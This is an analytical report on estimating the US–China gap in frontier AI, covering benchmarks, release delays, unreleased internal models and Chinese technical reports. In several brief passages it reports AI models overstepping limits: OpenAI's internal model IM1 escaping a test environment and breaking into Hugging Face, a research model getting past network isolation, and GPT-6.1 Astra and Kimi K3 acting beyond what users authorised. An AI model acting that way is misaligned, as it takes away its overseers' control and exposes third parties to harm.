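# Observing a Rival's AI Progress: Secrecy, Signalling and the Gap Between the United States and China

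## What outsiders can see of a country's AI progress

The United States and China are the two leading builders of advanced artificial intelligence, and each government tries to judge how far the other has progressed. Both watch frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu in China, and they decide most of what outsiders learn. Officials, analysts and journalists rely on test scores, papers, chip shipments, released models and any information from intelligence services.

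In the spring of 2026, estimates based on this kind of evidence varied widely on how far China trailed. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin's essay for the Asia Society, put the American lead at two to three months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated about seven months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI models, estimated about eight (CAISI 2026).

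People base policy arguments on estimates of America's lead over China. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that America is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their companies lead. By that argument, a two-month lead leaves almost no room to slow down. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

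### What the spring estimates measured

Epoch's figure is based on benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks used to score models. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many of them into a single scale. For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese model so far, finds the last date on which the leading American model scored no higher, and counts the time between the two dates. Scores within one point of each other count as equal. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

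The seven-month figure is an average over all those days, using data up to December 2025, so it doesn't measure the lead in spring 2026. Epoch's rule seems to give a lead of about eight months for mid-December 2025. The best Chinese models then scored around 145, and the best American model had last scored that low just before OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. But when DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, two of the three experts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) treated seven months as the current lead.

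CAISI's eight-month estimate describes the gap at one point in time. Its staff tested DeepSeek's V4, found it the most capable Chinese model they had evaluated, and placed it level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. In the paper it published with V4, DeepSeek estimated that the model trailed the frontier by only three to six months.

Graylin attributes the estimate of two to three months to "recent market data" and names no method or source. The accompanying evidence is mostly about popularity and price. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes developers' requests to many models, were Chinese. Models that Chinese companies launched around the Lunar New Year came within a few percent of the leading American models at about a tenth of the price. This is good evidence of value for money, but it doesn't yield a figure in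 months, so the estimate deserves less weight than the others.

Percentage gaps are also hard to interpret. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, calculated in October 2026 that Chinese models scored 3 percent below the American leaders, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called a gap of around 3 percent the lowest on record. Lea used one benchmark, LiveBench, on which a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and an Anthropic model 83.4. The following month, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported scores from a different index, by the firm Artificial Analysis: 47 for the best Chinese model and 65 for the best American one, a gap of 28 percent. A newer American model and a revised index explain some of the difference between the two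 percentages. Neither percentage shows how many months China is behind unless one knows how fast scores on that test are rising.

### From research to release

Work on a frontier model begins with small experiments in which staff test ideas about data, model design and training. Most of these experiments leave no public trace, but some ideas get out through papers, blog posts and people who change jobs. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also lists San Francisco house parties as a way ideas spread.

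The next stage is the training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's parameters, or weights, the internal numbers that determine how it responds. Developers call the amount of computing used to train or run a model its compute. Compute is easier to observe than research because outsiders can trace chip sales and locate data centres. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. ChinaTalk cites a ratio of 16 to one from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. That estimate compares each country's top laboratories and includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

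Chip counts are an imperfect guide to how capable a country's models are. The institute estimates that America's compute advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, nearly twice what Epoch observes. It attributes about six and a half months of the difference to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An observer who looked only at hardware would therefore have overstated the American lead. Electricity generation is a cruder measure and misleads in the other direction. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and commentators often cite this as a sign that it will win. Qian points out that industry uses almost two thirds of China's electricity, and that spare power cannot replace missing chips.

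When training ends, the developer has an internal model, one it has not released to the public. Its staff can use the model for coding or further research for weeks or months, while the company tests its abilities and risks, sometimes with outside help. The public learns very little of this unless the company talks or someone leaks. Governments may see more of their own country's models. Graylin notes that Chinese authorities review models before public release, which gives Beijing an early look at Chinese systems that Washington does not get.

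Release delay is the time between a developer first having a capability and the public being able to use or test it. Because of this delay, there are two gaps to estimate. The public gap is one country's lead on released models, and the true gap is its lead on the best models each country has, released or not. Epoch and CAISI both measured the public gap. ChinaTalk argues that this probably understates the American lead, since Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their best models for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out, and adds two months as a personal estimate. The choice of date can change the estimate by more than that. Epoch's table lists o3 as first published on 20 December 2024, nearly four months before its release, and counting from that day would turn the eight-month gap of December 2025 into twelve months.

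Outsiders get much of their evidence when a model is released, and opinion can change in a weekend. In June 2026 Zhipu released GLM-5.2, which drew praise in Silicon Valley for matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, meaning multi-step tasks that a model carries out by itself. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described China's progress toward frontier models as one of the biggest unknowns in AI security. The Trump administration was then still debating how Anthropic should release its newest models.

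### Open weights and closed models

Outsiders get different access to the two countries' leading models. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, according to Epoch, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model. The most advanced American models are closed, and users can reach them only through the developer's own service. CAISI could run DeepSeek's V4 on cloud chips under its own control, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup. A Chinese institute that wants to test a closed American model must send its questions to the company that built the model. Graylin adds that American companies can notice when Chinese laboratories are distilling their models, while a Chinese company cannot see what happens to its model on someone else's machine.

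The two countries' companies also publish different documents about their models. Chinese companies usually release a technical report with each major model, explaining how they built it and how it scored. American companies focus on system cards, long documents that cover a model's tested capabilities, risks and safeguards but usually contain little about how the company built it. Washington can therefore learn a good deal about how a Chinese model works, while Beijing can learn a lot about how an American model behaved in safety tests but little about how to build one.

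Epoch's data give a rough sense of how much this matters. Epoch estimates how many arithmetic operations went into training each model and rates its confidence in each estimate.

| Model | Developer | Access | Estimated training compute (operations) | Epoch's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | Open-weight | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot, China | Open-weight | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
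| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, US | Open-weight | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba, China | Closed | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, US | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic, US | Closed | No estimate | Unknown |

In these rows, confidence depends on how much access outsiders have to a model, not on which country it comes from. Outsiders can see as much of OpenAI's open-weight model as of DeepSeek's, and almost as little of Alibaba's closed model, Qwen3-Max, as of GPT-5. Qwen3-Max had one of the highest Chinese scores in Epoch's index at the end of 2025, so not all of China's best models were open.

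Openness among Chinese AI companies is mostly a business decision, which they can reverse. According to Graylin, Alibaba opened its Qwen models to attract cloud customers, and DeepSeek opened its models to attract researchers. ByteDance keeps its Doubao chatbot closed, and Alibaba is debating internally whether openness costs it too much revenue. A company can also become less open. DeepSeek's report on V3 named the chips that trained the model, but its report on V4 does not.

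The overlap between Chinese and open-weight models can also mislead observers. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, calculated 4.4 months from different data. Both figures compare open models with closed ones, but a Tom's Hardware headline, "China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind", presented the gap as one between China and America. That is understandable, since many of the best open models are Chinese. But Epoch's figure for the gap between the two countries is seven months since 2023, and a reader could easily mistake the difference in method and period for Chinese progress. In November Tom's Hardware cited Epoch for a gap of six to seven months between GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5.

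### Who gains from disclosure

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a report on the geopolitics of AI, argues that evidence stays thin because the American and Chinese governments and companies have no incentive to disclose their progress or constraints. The real state of the competition therefore rarely becomes clear until an event reveals it. The bank's example is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which showed that the gap was much narrower than many had expected. Graylin claims, without citing a source, that neither government had any significant idea of DeepSeek's advances beforehand. American advances can surprise China too. The bank reports that some people there call Anthropic's Mythos, a model with exceptional skill at finding security flaws, a "reverse DeepSeek".

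Secrecy is more likely to hide a country's constraints than its progress, because companies that need customers and investors have good reason to advertise what their models can do. Companies do sometimes disclose constraints. In April 2026, DeepSeek admitted that it lacked the chips to serve V4 Pro to most customers, perhaps because those customers would have noticed anyway.

Hidden models, withheld methods, selected scores and staged announcements distort how Washington and Beijing see each other's AI progress. Hidden models make a rival look weaker than it is. If ChinaTalk is right about release habits, they leave Beijing with the larger blind spot, but open weights don't show Washington which models DeepSeek has trained and not released.

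When developers withhold their methods, outsiders cannot be sure why a model is good. American officials assert that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips, and American companies accuse it of distillation. If both charges are true, V4 is weaker evidence of what China could do alone. American developers also publish little about training, so Beijing cannot easily tell how much of a new model's strength comes from better ideas and how much from more chips.

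When developers choose which test scores to publish, any resulting error usually makes their models look better. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 performed about as well as American models released two months earlier, while CAISI's own tests showed a gap of eight months. American companies also choose which tests to include in their launch announcements, and analysts in Beijing cannot run closed models on their own machines to check the results.

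Staged announcements are harder to correct for because observers must guess the motive. DeepSeek adapted V4 to run on Huawei's chips, reportedly at Beijing's direction. This adaptation advertises Chinese self-reliance, whatever its engineering merits. DeepSeek released the model one day after the White House formally accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale. Outsiders cannot tell whether either side chose its date with the other in mind.

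## Unreleased models and the delay before release

Epoch's seven months and CAISI's eight months are both public gaps. To calculate the true gap from a public one, an analyst also needs to know how long American and Chinese companies each hold their models before release. Outsiders know some of the American delays, usually as minimums, but they know much less about the Chinese ones.

### From the public gap to the true gap

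The calculation starts with a single level of capability, such as fixing a given share of real software bugs. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 defines the gap between two countries as the time one takes to develop the same capabilities as the other. Let A be the date when an American company first has a model at the chosen level, and C the date when a Chinese company first has one. The true gap is C − A.

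Outsiders usually cannot see either date. They see two release dates, each of which comes later by the length of the developer's release delay. So:

public gap = (C + Chinese delay) − (A + American delay)

Rearranging this gives:

true gap = public gap + American delay − Chinese delay

Suppose an American company reaches a given level of capability on 1 January and releases its model two months later, on 1 March. A Chinese company releases an equally capable model on 1 November, so the public gap is eight months. If the Chinese company held its model for one month before release, it reached that level on 1 October, and the true gap is nine months (8 + 2 − 1). If it held the model for five months, it reached that level on 1 June, and the true gap is five months (8 + 2 − 5). Outsiders would see the same releases in both cases.

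If American and Chinese companies delay releases equally, the delays don't change the apparent gap between the two countries, however long they are. Evidence that American companies have months of unreleased progress therefore doesn't show by itself that America's true lead exceeds its public one, because that also depends on how long Chinese companies wait.

Analysts often allow for unreleased models on one side only. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, warn that Epoch's figure probably understates the gap between open and closed models, since closed labs don't always release their best work. This is a fair warning, but developers of open-weight models can also hold a model back before publishing its weights.

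Modest uncertainty about the delays produces a wide range of estimates of the true gap. If the public gap is eight months, the American delay is one to five months and the Chinese delay is zero to four, the true gap could be from five to 13 months.

A change in how long developers hold models before release can also look like a change in the gap between them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the effects of restricting open-weight models, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body. In July 2026 the institute found that leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Its internal tests between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. Open-weight developers may have caught up by two or three months, but the lag would have shrunk just as much if closed developers had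 started holding their models for two or three months longer.

### Where the formula breaks down

Calculating the delay requires a release date, and some models never get one. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, learned of a 2022 Anthropic model that the company never released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Analysts can instead measure the delay for a capability, counting until the public can use any model that is equally good. They still can't calculate the full delay until such a model is public. Before then, outsiders can at best know its minimum length.

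Capabilities advance unevenly, so the size of the gap between two countries depends on the capability. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, compared with four months on Epoch's general index. Companies also release different abilities at different times. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) explains that Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, but adds safeguards to Fable in biology, cybersecurity and AI development. The delay before release may therefore have ended for ordinary office work while it continues for offensive hacking.

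An analyst must also use the release delay for the capability level being compared. CAISI placed DeepSeek's V4 level with GPT-5, so the American delay to add to its eight-month estimate is GPT-5's, from the summer of 2025. A longer delay from 2026 would apply to a different capability level. The lead at the level American companies have reached internally today is a separate quantity, and nobody can calculate it until a Chinese company reaches that level.

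Finally, the two delays affect the dates they modify. A Chinese company that distils an American model can't start until it has access to the model's outputs, so a longer American delay may push back the date on which the Chinese company reaches the same level. The formula describes past releases correctly but is a poor guide to what would happen if Washington or an American company changed its release policy.

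### American release delays

Long delays before release go back at least to GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022 and released in March 2023. For GPT-5, the best public evidence of the delay is the date outside testers got access. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, reports that METR received the model on 10 July 2025, four weeks before its release, so OpenAI must have had it for longer than that. That summer OpenAI also had a model that performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did not plan to release for months. Acharya and Delaney, in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, treat this as part of a growing pattern in which companies hold systems considerably stronger than those the public can use.

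Some companies released models sooner after finishing them. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Koray Kavukcuoglu, technology chief of its DeepMind laboratory, said his teams were ready to release by the time development finished (Albergotti, 2025, *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3*). This suggests a short delay, although he was promoting a launch and gave no dates.

Claude Mythos Preview had the best-documented long delay. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* reports that Anthropic's staff began using a first version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and gave it to roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, as Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* reported. From April, Beijing knew that the model existed but had no ordinary way to test it.

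Even testers with access to Mythos struggled to measure how far ahead it was. METR tested an early version in March, and The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a 50 percent time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning the model had an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person that long. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours because only five of METR's 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated 12 hours, with an interval of five to 66, for Claude Opus 4.6, which the public had been able to use since February. The intervals overlap so much that this test can't establish the size of the hidden lead.

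The American government has also affected release dates. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for almost three weeks to comply with US export controls, Xataka reports. AI Futures Notes describes the controls as a way of delaying Fable's deployment, and says the government also restricted the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A restriction before release lengthens the release delay, but Fable 5's delay had already ended when Anthropic suspended access. The controls may also have interrupted Anthropic's own use of Fable, which would have slowed the company's work.

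On 28 September 2026, the day before its developer conference, OpenAI announced that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model was more persistent at finishing tasks, but in tests it also went beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI cancelled the release but continued the research, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

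The table sets out the minimum delay that each of these cases supports, along with one of the unreleased Anthropic models that METR examined.

| Model | Earliest dated sign of it | Public access | Implied delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Training finished in August 2022 | March 2023 | About seven months |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | With METR on 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | At least four weeks |
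| Olympiad model (OpenAI) | Summer 2025 | OpenAI planned to wait for months | Months, no exact figure |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | In internal use on 24 February 2026 | Selected partners only, from April | Over seven months by October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Close to release on 28 September 2026 | None; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | At least seven weeks |
| "Model 2" (Anthropic) | Training finished in July 2026 | None by 5 November | At least three months |

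The public may have waited less time for these models' capabilities than for the models themselves. If Fable 5 was as good as Mythos Preview at ordinary work, the public waited less than four months for that ability. The same may be true of Model 2, since Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September. The sample is also skewed toward long delays, because most of these cases attracted attention when a company held something back, and a model released two weeks after training would attract little notice.

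Outsiders know of other internal models only from the models' output or from accidents. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* summarises an Axios report that a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with help from an unreleased Claude model. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model, so such work is unusually good evidence of a hidden capability. It doesn't show when the company first had that capability or how good the model is at anything else.

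The accident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recounts that OpenAI's investigation found an internal research model, IM1, had been the main driver. OpenAI had been running IM1 with reduced safeguards.

The Axios report of 24 November drew on more than two dozen people with knowledge of OpenAI and Anthropic. They described internal models far stronger than the public versions, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). With so many sources, it is hard to doubt that a difference exists. But "far stronger" can't be converted into months, and some of the sources wanted to stop training altogether, which gave them a reason to stress how powerful the models were.

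### METR's measurements inside Anthropic

METR has produced the most detailed outside account of a company's unreleased models. It examined Anthropic's internal data between 12 August and 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and about 15 interviews with staff. METR learned of three models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic had finished training in July, August to September, and September to October respectively.

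METR tested whether Anthropic's progress was speeding up by comparing how fast the scores of the company's models rose before and after October 2025. It used scores from AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025, they have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5, and METR explained that its own figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not launched, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the public models alone could still be read as showing a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the internal scores rule this reading out. However, the rise from 1.7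 to 1.9 is small compared with METR's confidence interval, so it is modest evidence on its own.

METR's figures measure the speed of progress, so they don't convert directly into months of hidden lead. But at 1.9 times the old pace, a company that holds back a model for two months hides nearly as much progress as it once did in four. An analyst who knew the length of the delay but assumed the old pace would underestimate how much stronger the internal model was.

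A company can also use an internal model to build the next one. METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that about 80 percent of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. In informal polls, staff with access to the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount. If the 80 percent estimate is roughly right, Anthropic's lead can grow while it waits to release a model.

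Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic also refused a small number of requests for data. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

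METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement. It also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. The study covers only one company. A Chinese analyst could learn from it that Anthropic had sped up and had three unreleased models, but very little about how Anthropic sped up.

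### Chinese release delays

The evidence on Chinese delays is far weaker. The view that Chinese companies hold models only briefly before release is based largely on how often they release them, as in ChinaTalk's analysis. Release frequency is a poor guide to how long they wait, because a company can release a new model every two months and still hold each one for four months.

Besides ByteDance's Doubao, China's closed models now include Alibaba's flagship Qwen4-Max, launched on 16 November 2026, TecAdmin reports. But a closed model can have a very short release delay, because the delay ends once customers can use it. The same is true of previews. DeepSeek offered a preview of R1 through its chatbot in November 2024, but outsiders could not run the full model themselves until it published the weights in January 2025.

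Open weights don't help with dates either, because they don't show when the company finished the model.

Chinese companies that trail the frontier have reason to release models quickly, because they have less to lose by showing their best work and more need of customers and attention. But the state reviews models before release, as Graylin notes, and any wait for approval adds to the delay. A shortage of chips could also leave a company with a finished model that it can't offer widely, although DeepSeek released V4 Pro despite such a shortage.

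None of this evidence establishes the length of the delay. The one-month delay in the worked example is an assumption, and nothing above rules out the five-month delay. Much of the American evidence exists because staff talked to journalists, a test went wrong or Anthropic invited METR in. A Chinese company could have a strong internal model without any of this happening, so a lack of similar reports from China would be weak evidence that no such models exist there.

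### Why delays grow and shrink

Safety testing sets a rough minimum for the delay before release. Under the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks, so a company that follows the code needs about a month. Testing takes longer when a model fails, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. Axios's sources say that researchers still have no reliable way to make stronger models respect safety limits, and that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing whether to keep the strongest models internal or offer them only for particular uses, such as mathematics. On 18 November OpenAI published stricter safety requirements, which it said could slow releases.

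Security gives companies another reason to wait. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a company choosing whether to release a new AI model to everyone at once or give it first to people who defend software. Early access lets defenders fix flaws while attackers have only the previous generation. In the paper's calibrated version, this cut the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.26. The benefit would shrink if a Chinese company published an open-weight model of similar strength, because attackers could use that instead. An American company's reasons for waiting therefore depend partly on how close it thinks China is.

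Commercial advantage is another reason to keep models internal. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about what companies would do with models that could carry out AI research. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and only four expected a public release. One participant predicted that companies would train a large model, keep it, and distil it into cheaper models for sale, partly because releasing the original would let others distil it. OpenAI has since shut down a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and attributed the campaign in part to people linked to China's Moonshot. Big Technology raised the possibility that talk of Mythos's danger was marketing or covered for a lack of compute to serve the model.

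Some rules lengthen the delay before release without restricting internal use. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to publish a transparency report before they release a frontier model. AI Futures Notes argues that delaying public release is a mistake unless companies also slow development and internal use, because otherwise their internal models pull further ahead of what the public can see. Requiring developers to report internal models would address that problem more directly.

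A pause in development, unlike a delay in release, postpones the date on which a company reaches a capability, so it reduces the true gap if China keeps working. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after an internal research model got past its network isolation. Anthropic delayed an early stage of training for a recent model while it strengthened security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Beijing would have trouble telling such pauses from a long release delay, since no new model appears in either case.

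Competition shortens the delay before release. Earlier in autumn 2026, OpenAI had shelved one release and Google had limited Gemini 4 Argon to selected cybersecurity workers, but between 9 and 18 November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models. The researchers interviewed about automated AI research also expected commercial pressure, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting to make capabilities public.

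A stock market listing probably adds to the pressure to release models, because shareholders want revenue and an internal model earns none directly. Anthropic is now listed, and on 24 November its shares fell below their offer price for the first time in premarket trading, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. In an Axios report published the same day, some employees said they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety, while an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold models back even at a cost to itself.

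## Technical reports from Chinese open-weight labs and closed American labs

When a company releases a model, its own documents become the main evidence of how it built the model. But Chinese technical reports and American system cards do not give a company's total spending, and they are unlikely to mention copying from a rival.

### What the documents contain

American secrecy about training goes back to March 2023, when OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Three years earlier, OpenAI had published GPT-3's parameter count and the mix of its training data.

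DeepSeek still publishes most of what OpenAI stopped publishing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its latest major report, contains much that a competent rival could reuse. It covers two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, or word fragment. The larger one, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, and gives the learning rates, the batch sizes and the stages at which it lengthened the training texts. It also reports that training error kept jumping, even after it returned to an earlier saved version of the model. DeepSeek found two fixes and admits that it doesn't fully understand why they work.

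The gaps in DeepSeek's V4 report are mostly in areas that interest governments. The report lists categories of training data, such as code, mathematics and web pages, but no sources. It omits the table of chip hours and costs that DeepSeek printed for V3, and it has no section on safety tests. It describes testing one technique on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but the speedups are for running models, so they don't show which chips trained V4. DeepSeek would have had good reason to advertise training a leading model on Huawei's chips, so its silence is weak evidence that it used Nvidia's.

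*GLM-5* (2026), the report from Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, is easy to misread in the same way. Z.ai says it adapted the model to seven Chinese chip platforms from the first day, including Cambricon and Huawei's Ascend. The work ranged from low-level code to the software that serves the model to users. This is good evidence that GLM-5 can run on Chinese chips, but by itself it doesn't show which chips Z.ai used to train the model.

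Moonshot published information on Kimi K3 in two steps. Its launch post of 16 July 2026, *Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026), gave the model's total size of 2.8 trillion parameters, its main design features and a long table of test scores, including many tests on which K3 lost to American models. The post gave no figures for training data, compute or cost. On 27 July, Moonshot released the weights, a technical report and some of its training software, according to Lv (2026) in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. A set of independent research notes, also titled *Kimi K3*, lists the report's topics, which include data, reinforcement learning and Moonshot's method for predicting how the model would improve with scale.

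The launch post contains no safety tests either, but in it Moonshot warns that K3 "may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when instructions are ambiguous. Moonshot advises customers who need firm boundaries to write them into the model's instructions. Two months later, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over a fault that sounds similar.

American system cards instead give long accounts of tests for help with biological weapons or hacking and for deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour. They usually describe training data in a few broad categories and give no parameter count. They can still contain evidence about the pace of research, as Anthropic's card for Haiku 5.5 did. Chinese companies publish some evidence of this kind too. DeepSeek surveyed 85 of its own developers and researchers, and 52 percent said V4-Pro was ready to be their main coding model. Moonshot says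 that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on speeding up low-level chip code. So Moonshot was using K3 internally before its release, though it gives no date from which to calculate the delay.

| | DeepSeek V4 | Kimi K3 | OpenAI and Anthropic system cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Detailed | Detailed, and visible in the weights | Usually none |
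| Parameters | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion active | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion active | Usually none |
| Training data | 33 trillion tokens, no named sources | No volume at launch; a topic of the later report | Broad categories |
| Training method | Detailed recipe | Detailed in the later report | General outline |
| Compute and cost | Not stated | Not stated at launch | Usually none |
| Training chips | Not named | Not named at launch | Usually none |
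| Scores | Many, chosen by DeepSeek | Many, chosen by Moonshot | Many, chosen by the developer |
| Safety tests | No section | None at launch | Most of the document |

All three columns contain scores that the developers picked themselves, and CAISI's retest of V4 showed how much that can matter.

### What outsiders can learn from the weights

Published weights let outsiders fill in some of what a company leaves out. Moonshot's launch post didn't say how many of K3's parameters work on each token. Once the weights were public, *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on model design, put the figure at 104 billion and described the type of each of K3's 93 layers from the released configuration file. The paper also lists a 2.4-trillion-parameter model that its developer previewed three days after K3, but marks that model's layout as undisclosed.

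These numbers give a rough estimate of how much computation each model needs to run. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter to produce one token, or about 208 billion for K3 and 98 billion for V4-Pro. K3 therefore needs roughly twice as much computation per token, before counting the work of handling long texts. K3's weights would fill about 1.4 terabytes at half a byte per parameter, and Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more chips, so few people can run it well even though anyone can download it. For a closed model, outsiders see only the price, which may include a large profit or a subsidy.

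If the company also publishes the number of training tokens, an analyst can estimate the compute behind the main training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The factor of six comes from two operations per parameter to make each prediction and about four more to correct the model afterwards. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on K3's predecessor, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. The formula yields 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations, the same as Epoch's estimate. For V4-Pro it yields about 9.7 × 10²⁴, roughly three times the Kimi K2 figure and about a seventh of Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5.

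Without the token count, the estimate is much less precise. An analyst who had only K3's weights would get 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations by assuming that Moonshot used as much data as for K2, and 2.1 × 10²⁵ by assuming as much as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. The analyst could not tell from the weights which figure is closer.

Open weights also let outsiders test a model without its safeguards and without the developer's permission. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls and cyber security, reports that K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, which tests a model's ability to write working attacks on browser software. The best earlier open-weight model scored 24 percent. In a simulated multi-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged step 28.5, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. Testers ran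 the closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which requires the developer's cooperation. The paper cautions that K3's overall score rests on a single benchmark.

The information missing from the weights is mostly about how the model was developed. DeepSeek says it restarted V4's training after errors, but not how often, and it doesn't say how many designs it abandoned. Such work can use far more compute than the final training run. Epoch has estimated that most of OpenAI's 2024 research compute went to experiments rather than to training the models it released. The weights also don't show where the data came from, how many chips the company has, or whether it has already finished a successor.

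### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek's report on V3, published in December 2024, contains one of the best-known cost figures in AI, which is accurate but can mislead. The figure is the number of hours that Nvidia H800 chips spent on training, multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

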